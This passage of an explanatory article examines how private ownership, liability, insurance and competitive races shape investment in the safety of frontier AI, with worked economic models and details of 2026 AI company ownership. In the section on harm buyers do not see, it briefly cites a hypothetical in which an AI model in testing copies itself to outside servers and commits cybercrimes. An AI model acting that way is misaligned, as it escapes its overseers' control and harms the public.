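# Private ownership of AI: its effect on which capabilities are built, and on safety and durability

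## Who owns advanced AI, and what the question asks

Private ownership of AI means that a company or its investors, rather than a state or the public, control an AI system and have a claim on its profits. Nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are privately owned. Economists have argued for decades about how private ownership affects the quality of prisons, hospitals and railways, and much of that argument applies to AI. Companies may develop the abilities that sell and neglect others that would be worth more to the public. The pursuit of profit may also lead them to spend too little on making their systems safe, dependable and long-lasting.

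A private owner, such as a baker who owns a bakery, decides what the business makes and keeps the money left after paying the bills. The right to decide matters because no agreement covers everything. A lease may set the rent without mentioning the colour of the front door, in which case the landlord chooses the colour. Economists use the term "residual control rights" for an owner's right to decide whatever no contract or law has settled. Contracts and laws leave much of AI development unsettled. If a test gives a worrying result a week before launch, often no contract or law determines whether the company must wait, so whoever controls the company decides. The formal economic model of ownership starts from residual control rights.

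An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Smoke from a neighbour's wood stove is a cost of this kind, and pollination by a neighbour's bees is a benefit. When a fraudster pays for an AI model and uses it to write convincing letters, the company collects the subscription and the victim bears the loss. Under-investment in safety means spending less on safety than would be best once everyone's losses are counted, including the victim's.

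Safety, reliability and durability are easy to confuse. A safe kettle does not scald or electrocute anyone, a reliable one boils water every morning, and a durable one still works in ten years, with replacement lids still on sale. A kettle that never heats up is safe but useless. In AI, safety means that a model does not cause serious harm to its users or to others, and reliability means that it does its task correctly time after time. Durability is how long a product keeps working and stays available to the people who rely on it. For most AI products, this depends on how long the company chooses to keep running them.

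### The owners in December 2026

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both listed on the stock exchange. Anyone may buy shares in a listed company, which is why it is called a "public company", but it is still privately owned in the sense used above. Buying the shares doesn't bring much control. Alphabet's and Meta's founders hold shares with ten votes each, which lets Mark Zuckerberg alone outvote all of Meta's other shareholders. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of the rocket maker SpaceX since early 2026, and SpaceX went public in June.

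OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a profit-making arm to raise money. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. At the time of the reorganisation, the foundation held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

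Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, is also a public benefit corporation. It filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) called the offering the biggest ever. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and nearer $1 trillion nine days later.

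What those investors bought is unusual, because Anthropic has pulled apart the two halves of ownership, control and the claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, sets out what each class carries:

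| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone who buys on the exchange | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other directors | No |
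| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, meant to help keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The extent of its power is disputed. It formally chooses most of the directors, as it did before the listing, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four trust-elected seats out of seven, one of them vacant. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the full prospectus and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. If that reading is right, the main restraint on Anthropic's investors is for now the judgement of founders who own a great deal of stock themselves.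 The public-benefit duty is a weak safeguard, since Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, and not other people affected by the company's conduct.

*Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Two days later, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported the chief executive's reason, that the company wanted to put safety and alignment first. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI is now expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at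 $1.4 trillion or more, but it cut both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected. The weak interest does not prove the stated reason for the delay false, but it does mean that OpenAI depends on investors' goodwill whether or not its shares trade on an exchange.

The leading Chinese developers are mostly private companies as well. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed retail and cloud group, and venture investors backed Moonshot AI. State-backed funds have bought stakes in some of their rivals, such as Zhipu, so private and state ownership partly overlap in China. Many of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, keep and run. They give up part of their control by doing so, because they cannot recall the copies.

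Few models are publicly funded. The best known is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with its training data and code. It is far smaller and less capable than the frontier models, so a direct comparison of public and private AI is almost useless for isolating the effect of ownership. Any difference in safety or usefulness between Apertus and a Google model could come from the gap in budget as easily as from the owner.

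### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who say that "the profit motive" makes AI less safe may have any of four contrasts in mind.

One distinction is between private and state ownership. Another is between for-profit and non-profit organisations, both of which can be private, as a hospital chain and a charity that runs a hospital are. OpenAI combines the two forms, with a non-profit controlling a business that has to earn money for its investors.

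The number of competitors is also a separate matter from who owns them. A private monopolist has no rival to beat to market, and two state laboratories in hostile countries may race each other hard. Fewer competitors would not necessarily mean more care, since a company that everyone depends on may expect the government to rescue it and so take greater risks.

Financial pressure also varies a great deal among owners of the same kind, and Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to measure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlighted the company's $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Yet by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company can easily pay its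 near-term bills, but it can meet its long-term commitments only if it grows very fast. Nolan reported that former allies now openly doubt whether its culture of caution can survive on the stock market. The company replied that it wants AI companies to compete on safety.

Evidence about one of these contrasts does not settle the others. If non-profit clinics were found to make fewer mistakes than for-profit ones, that would be a reason to look again at OpenAI's foundation, but it would not be evidence about clinics run by a ministry. Or suppose bus companies skip maintenance when they are close to bankruptcy. A city-owned bus service might do the same after a budget cut. The remedy would then be steadier funding, and changing the owner would achieve little. In practice, several things tend to change at once. An investor who buys a firm with borrowed money changes both its owner and its debts,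 and if the investor already owns a rival, the market also loses a competitor. A study that compares the firm before and after the sale measures the combined effect of these changes unless its design can separate them.

### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) is the broadest official review of the subject, and came out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chaired the group of 96 experts, who attribute the incentive to cut corners to costs. Training a leading model is very expensive (they cite an estimate of $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), while answering one more question costs a few cents. A company that gets ahead can therefore serve a huge market cheaply, which leaves the runner-up at a serious disadvantage. If skipping some safety tests would win the lead, companies are strongly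 tempted to do so. The experts add that many harms from AI are externalities, and that markets tend to spend too little on preventing delayed damage.

They acknowledged that much of this was inference. "Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking", they wrote, so they relied on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. They also noted that a company that releases a dangerous model may lose its users' trust, which could make safety profitable in the long run. The winner-takes-all argument is stronger when an answer costs little compared with the training. Newer models often work through a problem at length before they answer, which, as Bengio noted in a late addition to the report, makes them more expensive to use. Heavy use of such models therefore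 weakens the argument somewhat.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), classifies these problems as "market failures". Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the people harmed are not customers. It gives the example of someone using a person's likeness to make intimate images without consent, which harms the victim but doesn't add to the developer's costs. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The law might make developers pay for such harms, but it is uncertain whether existing liability rules can do so when model developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and there is limited evidence that voluntary measures work over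 the long term.

Bengio and colleagues list three other groups of problems beside market failures, and not all of them have to do with profit. One is that no developer can reliably make a model do what its makers want, or trace how it arrived at a particular answer. A ministry that owned a frontier model would have the same problem. It might also rush development, since governments that regard AI as a strategic asset have their own reasons to put speed before safety. An unsafe model from a private company therefore does not prove that private ownership made it unsafe.

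### Kinds of evidence

Because there is so little direct research, the case has to draw on indirect evidence. Formal models show which assumptions lead to under-investment, but not how large the effect is. Studies of hospitals, airlines and other industries measure actual injuries and failures. The better ones follow organisations through a change of owner and compare them with similar organisations that kept theirs, which helps isolate the cause. However, it is uncertain how far a result about hospitals applies to software.

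Counts of research papers and benchmark results show where companies put their effort, but not what a different owner would have built with the same money. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as whether they train a model to win customers, and hold the rest fixed. This is the cleanest test of a mechanism, but the simulated market has no managers, shareholders or courts. The record of the AI companies is the only evidence about the actual firms under actual pressure. However, there are only a handful of them, and much of what outsiders know comes from what they chose to publish.

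## Why a private owner may cut costs at the expense of safety

The best-known economic model of ownership and quality is about prisons. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Their answer depends on non-contractible quality, which both sides can see but a contract can't secure because no court could check it. For example, a contract can't easily require guards to stay calm in a fight, though it can fix the number of meals prisoners get each day.

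### The model

A single manager runs the prison and can put effort into cutting costs (e) and raising quality (i). Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), for instance because cheaper guards have less training. Raising quality adds β(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvement. All amounts are in money, and each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. The original contract is too vague to forbid either kind of change, and neither side can go to court over e, i or the resulting quality.

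Society does best when c(e) − b(e) − e + β(i) − i is as large as possible. This means cutting costs until the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover that effort and the quality it destroys, or c'(e) − b'(e) = 1, where ' marks the effect of one more unit of effort. For improvements, the condition is β'(i) = 1.

A private owner has the residual control rights, so it can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving, while the government and the prisoners bear the loss of quality. The owner therefore cuts too much, stopping only when c'(e) = 1. But the government pays nothing extra for a better prison until it and the owner agree on a new price. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the owner works on quality only until β'(i)/2 = 1, which is too little.

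A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change and must bargain over both. How much the manager gets depends on how hard he or she is to replace. If a replacement could carry out some of the manager's ideas, only the remaining share, λ, is open to bargaining, and the manager receives half of it. The two conditions become (λ/2)(c'(e) − b'(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β'(i) = 1. The manager now takes lost quality into account, since the government would refuse a saving that did more harm than good. But a manager who gets at most half of the reward has little reason to look for savings or improvements.

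Private provision is therefore always cheaper, because the private owner cuts costs too much and the public manager cuts them too little. Quality may be higher or lower under private ownership. The private owner's cost cutting does more damage, but the owner works at least as hard on improvements, and harder if the public manager is even partly replaceable.

### A worked example

Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = 0.5e and β(i) = 4√i, in millions of dollars. The square roots mean that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. For the private owner, c'(e) is 2/√e, which equals 1 when e = 4. That effort saves 8, destroys 2 of quality and costs 4, a net gain of 2. On the quality side, half of 2/√i equals 1 when i = 1, which adds 4 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 3. The total is 5. The same steps give the other rows:

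| | e | i | Costs saved | Change in quality | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1.78 | 4 | 5.33 | +7.11 | 6.67 |
| Private owner | 4 | 1 | 8 | +2.00 | 5 |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 3.20 | +3.68 | 5.24 |
| Public manager, λ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.78 | +1.90 | 3.23 |

A public manager whom nobody could replace does slightly better than the private owner. When λ is 0.5, the public manager does much worse, and the private prison is cheaper and very slightly better in quality.

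Small changes reverse the ranking. The public manager's lead disappears if λ falls below about 0.92 or, with λ at 1, if the damage from cost-cutting is less than about 0.41e instead of 0.5e. More damage favors the public manager. If b(e) = e, the private owner still spends 4 of effort to save 8 but now destroys 4 of quality, so the cost-cutting yields no net gain and the total falls to 3. Even the public manager with λ at 0.5 then does slightly better, at 3.03.

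Hart and colleagues concluded that private companies should collect rubbish, because a careless worker does little lasting damage. They also favoured private weapons makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. Public provision is better when the damage from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings, and either improvements matter little or public staff have strong incentives.

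This assumes that the government acts in the public interest. A corrupt politician would privatise too much, because a company would pay a bigger bribe for a prison than a would-be warden would pay for a job he could lose the next day. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs would privatise too little.

The evidence on prisons was thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. In a fifteen-month evaluation in Tennessee, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In New Jersey, the contractor ESMOR ran a detention centre for immigrants and hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which its contract allowed. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay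 phone. The vague contract was only part of the trouble, because ESMOR had also broken the contract's rules on training and the immigration service had done too little to enforce them.

Later contracts did not solve the problem. According to the Brookings Institution, these contracts pay by the number of beds in use and typically offer no reward for keeping former prisoners from reoffending. Private prisons can also limit which prisoners they take, which makes it hard to compare them with public ones. Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, proposed a compromise in which a company runs the prison under state-appointed supervisors. The supervisors have no share in the savings, so they have less reason to overlook a drop in quality.

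### How well the model fits AI companies

An AI company can shorten testing before a launch, much as a prison company can shorten guard training. Hart and colleagues point out that the contract in their model can also be read as a regulation. Like that contract, rules for AI are bound to be incomplete, since nobody can list in advance everything a new system might do.

AI is probably closest to health care, on which they reached no firm conclusion. In both fields, improvements are extremely valuable, which favours private ownership, but careless cost-cutting can be extremely harmful, which favours public ownership. The value of λ for AI is also uncertain. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so a state laboratory might have to offer them strong rewards, but civil service pay scales might not allow it.

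Hart and colleagues probably make private ownership look safer than it is by ruling out cases in which an extra unit of cost-cutting destroys more quality than it saves in money. Skipping a month of tests on an AI system might save a few million dollars and allow billions of dollars of harm. If b(e) were 3e in the example, the private owner would still choose e = 4, because someone else bears the damage, and the total would be a loss of 5. With the irreplaceable public manager, the total would still be a gain of 3.96.

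The biggest difference between the model and the AI industry is that the model has one government buying from one supplier, whereas most AI companies sell to businesses and consumers who can go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues briefly considered this second case. If buyers can judge quality and suppliers compete perfectly at every level of quality, any drop in quality lowers the price by as much as it lowers the value to buyers. The private owner then has exactly the right incentives and reaches the full 6.67, which a public manager cannot.

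That result holds only for quality that buyers care about and can see. Suppose "quality" means protecting bystanders, who pay the company nothing. Then nobody rewards the owner for improvements, so i falls to zero and the total is 2. With the same technology and the same owner, the total ranges from 2 to 6.67, depending on who suffers from poor quality and whether buyers can recognise it before they buy.

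### Harm that buyers do not see or do not suffer

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguished accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Trout works for an insurer of AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but this part of the argument is standard economics. Customers will pay less for a product they expect to harm them. For example, AI models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which makes banks and other cautious customers slow to rely on them. A company that fixed this would win a great deal of business, so it has a strong reason to try.

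Other accidents hardly affect what customers will pay. Trout gives the example of an AI model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. A company that spends heavily on preventing such a rare event has little to show its customers for the money, because the event probably would not have happened that year anyway.

Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many researchers wanted more of it, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. This is weak evidence, because the survey recorded opinions, not company spending.

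Customers may also be unable to judge the risks to themselves. The economic models that Trout reviewed generally find that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further that safety falls below the best level. Hart and colleagues worried about this in hospitals, where patients often can't tell that a hospital has withheld treatment to save money, and so don't leave. A business can check in an afternoon whether an AI model writes good computer code, but it would struggle to find out whether the model will one day leak its clients' records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that regulators cannot verify what AI companies claim about safety, so they may not be much better placed than customers. The prison model assumes that the government can see the quality of what it buys, so it may understate the problem for AI.

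### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Courts could in principle correct these incentives by making companies pay for all the harm they cause. This fails if a company can't pay in full, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. That person can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000.

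In Shavell's model, the best level of care x minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. Suppose that a company with $1 billion could cause a $10 billion disaster, and that an $8 million safety measure would cut the probability of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so it is well worth having. But under strict liability, in which the company pays whenever it causes harm, the measure would save the company only half a percent of $1 billion, or $5 million. This is less than the measure costs, so the company does without it.

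Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. Spending $8 million on the safety measure is then worthwhile, because it frees the company from its entire expected bill of $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion). Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence for this reason. However, the court has to know what proper care is, which is difficult with a technology that changes every few months.

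A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause may occasionally be too careful. Its victims could otherwise have claimed the money it spends on precautions, so precautions are in effect cheaper for it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, showed that this can happen only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not with those that make it less severe. The effect is also small when an accident was already unlikely, so it gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

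Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. In 2025 Trout thought that many of the start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. The doubt about Anthropic is now out of date, because Mowshowitz found $131 billion in its accounts, more than six times the $20 billion. None of these companies could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars.

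The problem is more immediate for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal help, many of which have limited funds and use their contracts to limit their liability. Their customers often turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, so they can hardly afford to sue when the advice is wrong.

### What makes safety pay

A company usually has more to lose than its present assets. Trout criticises the simple judgment-proof model for leaving out future profits, which may be worth far more than those assets if the company is growing fast. A shutdown puts those profits at risk. For example, a company that sells $12 billion of access to its AI models each year would lose about $1 billion in sales for every month that a fault or a court order kept them offline. This gives the company a strong reason to prevent failures that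 would stop the service, but a much weaker reason to prevent harm that the service causes while working normally, such as helping a fraudster.

A good reputation also lets a company charge more and keep its customers. *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) points out that companies would in theory provide good quality whatever their legal form if the market punished poor quality severely enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to win customers. This suggests customers value safety, but a company can advertise a measure that doesn't work. Reputation encourages safety most when failures come to light quickly and people can tell whose product was responsible. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. A disaster at one would frighten customers away from the others,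 so each company bears only part of the damage its carelessness would do to the industry.

Insurance can make a company pay for risks in advance, through its premiums. Shavell showed that under compulsory full insurance, a company takes the best level of care if the insurer can see how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company takes no care at all, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium stays the same. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a legal requirement that companies hold a minimum level of assets. Such a requirement would give companies more to lose, but it could also shut out small firms that do more good than harm.

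For AI, most of this is still hypothetical. Insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the mistakes AI has made so far, according to Trout, although insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Catastrophes are largely uninsured, because standard policies exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and cap the payment for any single claim. Trout wants the law to make leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally with one specialised insurer they own jointly. Such an insurer could also pay for safety research, as car insurers do by funding an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers can test a car by crashing it, but it is much less clear how they would tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. By Shavell's reasoning, compulsory cover could do harm if they can't.

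### Non-profit status as a promise to buyers

A founder can also reassure customers by giving up the right to the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, showed why even a selfish founder might do so. Parents often pay a nursery in advance and worry that it will then hire cheaper, less competent teachers. Suppose that hiring such a teacher saves $100, but the founder would give up $60 to avoid the guilt or lost respect. If the nursery is for profit, the founder keeps the $100 and hires the cheaper teacher. In a non-profit, the founder can only spend the money on things like a nicer office or longer holidays. If those are worth $50 to the founder, he or she won't hire the cheaper teacher. Parents know this and will pay more for a place, which may leave the founder better off than if the nursery were for profit.

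If the guilt or lost respect from withholding each unit of quality is as bad for the founder as losing s dollars, a for-profit founder improves quality until the next unit would cost s. A non-profit founder who values a dollar of such benefits at only d continues until the next unit would cost s/d. If d is 0.5, the non-profit founder will pay up to twice as much as the for-profit founder for the last unit of quality.

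The mechanism mainly protects people who deal with the organisation, such as customers, donors and employees. It protects bystanders only if harming them also troubles the founder or damages the organisation's reputation. The mechanism is also hard to test. Glaeser and Shleifer note that quality that is hard to prove in court is usually hard for researchers to measure, which may be why some studies found no difference between for-profit and non-profit hospitals.

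A non-profit founder's promise not to keep the profits is worthless if the founder can collect the money, turn the organisation into an ordinary company and then keep them. American law restricts this, but abuses occur. Non-profit status also becomes less attractive as profits rise, because the founder can benefit from them only through perks such as nicer offices, which have limited value. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later turned to investors, fits that pattern.

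Non-profits often also choose directors who can't benefit personally from the organisation's money, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust borrows this practice. But in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, quality improves because the person who decides whether to cut it gains less by doing so. The trust doesn't reduce what Anthropic's founders, who are shareholders, stand to gain from such cuts.

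## How competition changes the incentive to be safe

The owner in the prison model has no rival to beat, but an AI company that stops to test its systems may lose customers to a faster one. Economists study this pressure with models of races, in which the first to finish wins a prize and taking care slows a competitor down.

This contest is an illustration, not a published model. Each of n firms divides one unit of effort between speed, s, and safety, 1 − s. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − s, and the winner collects the prize only if the system is safe.

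If the rivals' speeds add up to R, a firm with speed s can expect to earn s(1 − s)/(s + R) of the prize. More speed makes a win more likely, but also more likely to be worthless. The two effects balance when (1 − 2s)(s + R) = s(1 − s). In equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing its own speed. The n firms are identical, so they all choose the same speed and R = (n − 1)s. Substituting this and dividing by s gives n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s. Speed is therefore (n − 1)/(2n − 1) and safety is n/(2n − 1), which is 67 percent for two firms, 56 percent for five and 53 percent for ten, compared with 100 percent for a firm with no rival.

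The firms gain nothing by giving up safety. If two firms both worked very slowly, each would still win half the time, and the winner's system would almost certainly be safe. But each risks losing if it stays slow, because the other might speed up a little.

So far, a disaster costs the winner its prize and harms nobody else. Suppose that it also costs every firm, winner or loser, as much as the prize is worth. Speed then falls to (n − 1)/(3n − 1):

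| Firms | Safety if only the winner loses | Safety if every firm loses | Average result per firm if every firm loses (share of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | +100% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | +20% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 0 |
| 5 | 56% | 71% | −14% |
| 10 | 53% | 69% | −24% |

Competing firms are more careful because a failure of any firm's system would harm them all. When there are more than three firms, each would be better off if the race had never started. But none drops out, because a firm that leaves gives up its chance of winning and is still harmed if another firm's system fails.

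Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as assuming that safety slows a team down, that the winner's level of safety alone determines the risk of disaster, and that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also rose when the teams knew more about each other. A team that knows it is just behind may also know how much safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

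### More firms, and a cautious public one

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, added market structure to this kind of race. In their model, firms with limited resources compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

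They also found a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway, as in the lower rows of the table. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the authors' policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure to keep up.

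More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra money or computing power may make AGI safer, because the firms can then work on safety as well as speed. A limit on computer chips could therefore increase risk in that market but reduce it in a crowded one. The paper suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

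Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project entering the competition can improve welfare "in some environments". The project might reach AGI safely itself, and it might also encourage private rivals to be more careful.

The illustrative contest suggests why this works only in some cases. In the version where a disaster hurts every firm, adding a public laboratory that puts just 5 percent of its effort into speed slightly lowers the chance that the winner's system is unsafe. With two private firms, the chance falls from 20 to 19.3 percent, and the firms speed up slightly because they have one more competitor. With five private firms, it falls from 28.6 to 27.7 percent, and the firms slow down very slightly because losing to a careful laboratory is less dangerous than losing to a careless one. Replacing a private firm with the public laboratory lowers the risk more,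 to 26.2 percent if there were five firms and to 9.9 percent if there were two. In this example, taking over one of two leading companies and slowing it down would reduce the risk far more than starting a third laboratory.

All of this assumes that the public laboratory is cautious. If a government told it to win, it would race like the private companies. The benefit comes from a believable commitment to go slowly. According to UChicago Harris, a private company that could convincingly commit to caution should also lead its competitors to slow down. Ownership therefore matters insofar as it affects who can keep that commitment. A public laboratory has no shareholders to satisfy, but a new government can change its instructions.

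### Launching now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the timing of a release instead of the division of effort. It begins with a monopolist. If the company's system is safe, the company earns 1 and consumers gain a further C. With probability p the system is unsafe, and society loses D, of which the company has to pay L.

If the company cannot test first, it launches when 1 − p is greater than pL. A launch benefits society when (1 − p)(1 + C) is greater than pD. The two conditions are the same when L = D/(1 + C), and Choi and colleagues show that this also holds when the company can test first and launch later. For example, suppose consumers gain 3 for every 1 the company earns, and a disaster would cost 40. The right liability is then 10, and a launch is worthwhile for both the company and society if p is below 9.1 percent. If the company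 had to pay the full 40, it would launch only if p were below 2.4 percent, and so would hold back products worth having. If it had to pay only 5, it would accept a risk of up to 16.7 percent.

A monopolist that collects a quarter of the benefit should therefore pay for a quarter of the harm. AI companies don't collect all the benefit they create, which qualifies the usual complaint that they don't pay for all the damage they do. But this offers little reassurance when the harm is so large that a company could not pay even its proper share.

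Choi and colleagues then added a second company and a second period. Launching in the first period reveals whether a system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. A company that waits can test its system privately. But a rival that has launched successfully in the meantime keeps more than half of the market.

Suppose that each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe and that a failure would cost a lone company five times one period's profit. An early launch then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 in expected profit less 1 in expected liability). Suppose also that tests catch every fault, that the two periods count equally, and that the risks are partly correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), for instance because both companies build on similar methods. Their formulas give each company these expected profits:

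| First mover's later market share | Both wait | Both launch | Launches alone | Waits while the rival launches | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Both wait or both launch |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.22 | Both launch |

In every row, both companies do better if both wait. But with an 80 percent share at stake, each gains by launching early whether or not the other does, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. At 70 percent, a company launches early only if it expects its rival to do so, out of "fear of missing out". At 60 percent, there is no race.

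The gain from going first is the chance that both systems are safe (72 percent here) multiplied by the amount by which the first mover's share exceeds one half. A race is certain if this gain exceeds the 0.2 loss from launching early. It is possible if the gain exceeds half of that loss, because two companies that launch together split the loss between them. Systems that are more alike are more likely to both be safe and compete later, which makes an early lead more valuable. Choi and colleagues therefore want policies that encourage a variety of methods and make leads smaller, such as public support for open-weight models.

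The opposite failure, in which neither company is willing to launch first, occurs when tests are poor and each company can learn a lot from the other's launch. Suppose that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 22 percent chance of a fault. Suppose also that tests catch 80 percent of faults and that the first company to launch would keep only 55 percent of the market. A company that launches alone expects to earn 0.11, while the rival that watches and copies its success expects 0.35. If both wait, each gets 0.19. Each company therefore prefers to wait, even though one early launch would earn them 0.46 together instead of 0.38.

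When each company waits for the other to launch first, it hurts the companies but not necessarily anyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would be bad enough for society, and the two periods matter about equally, it is best for neither company to launch early. Companies that wait to learn from a rival's launch would then protect the public without intending to. For a given lead, companies race to the bottom at lower levels of risk and hesitate to go first at higher levels. At very high risk, neither launches early under any arrangement.

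The assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

### When customers compete on safety

Many businesses build services on a model they rent from an AI company. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a single model provider whose customers compete with one another. For example, the customers could be travel agencies with AI chatbots, where an agency loses business if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for additional safety training.

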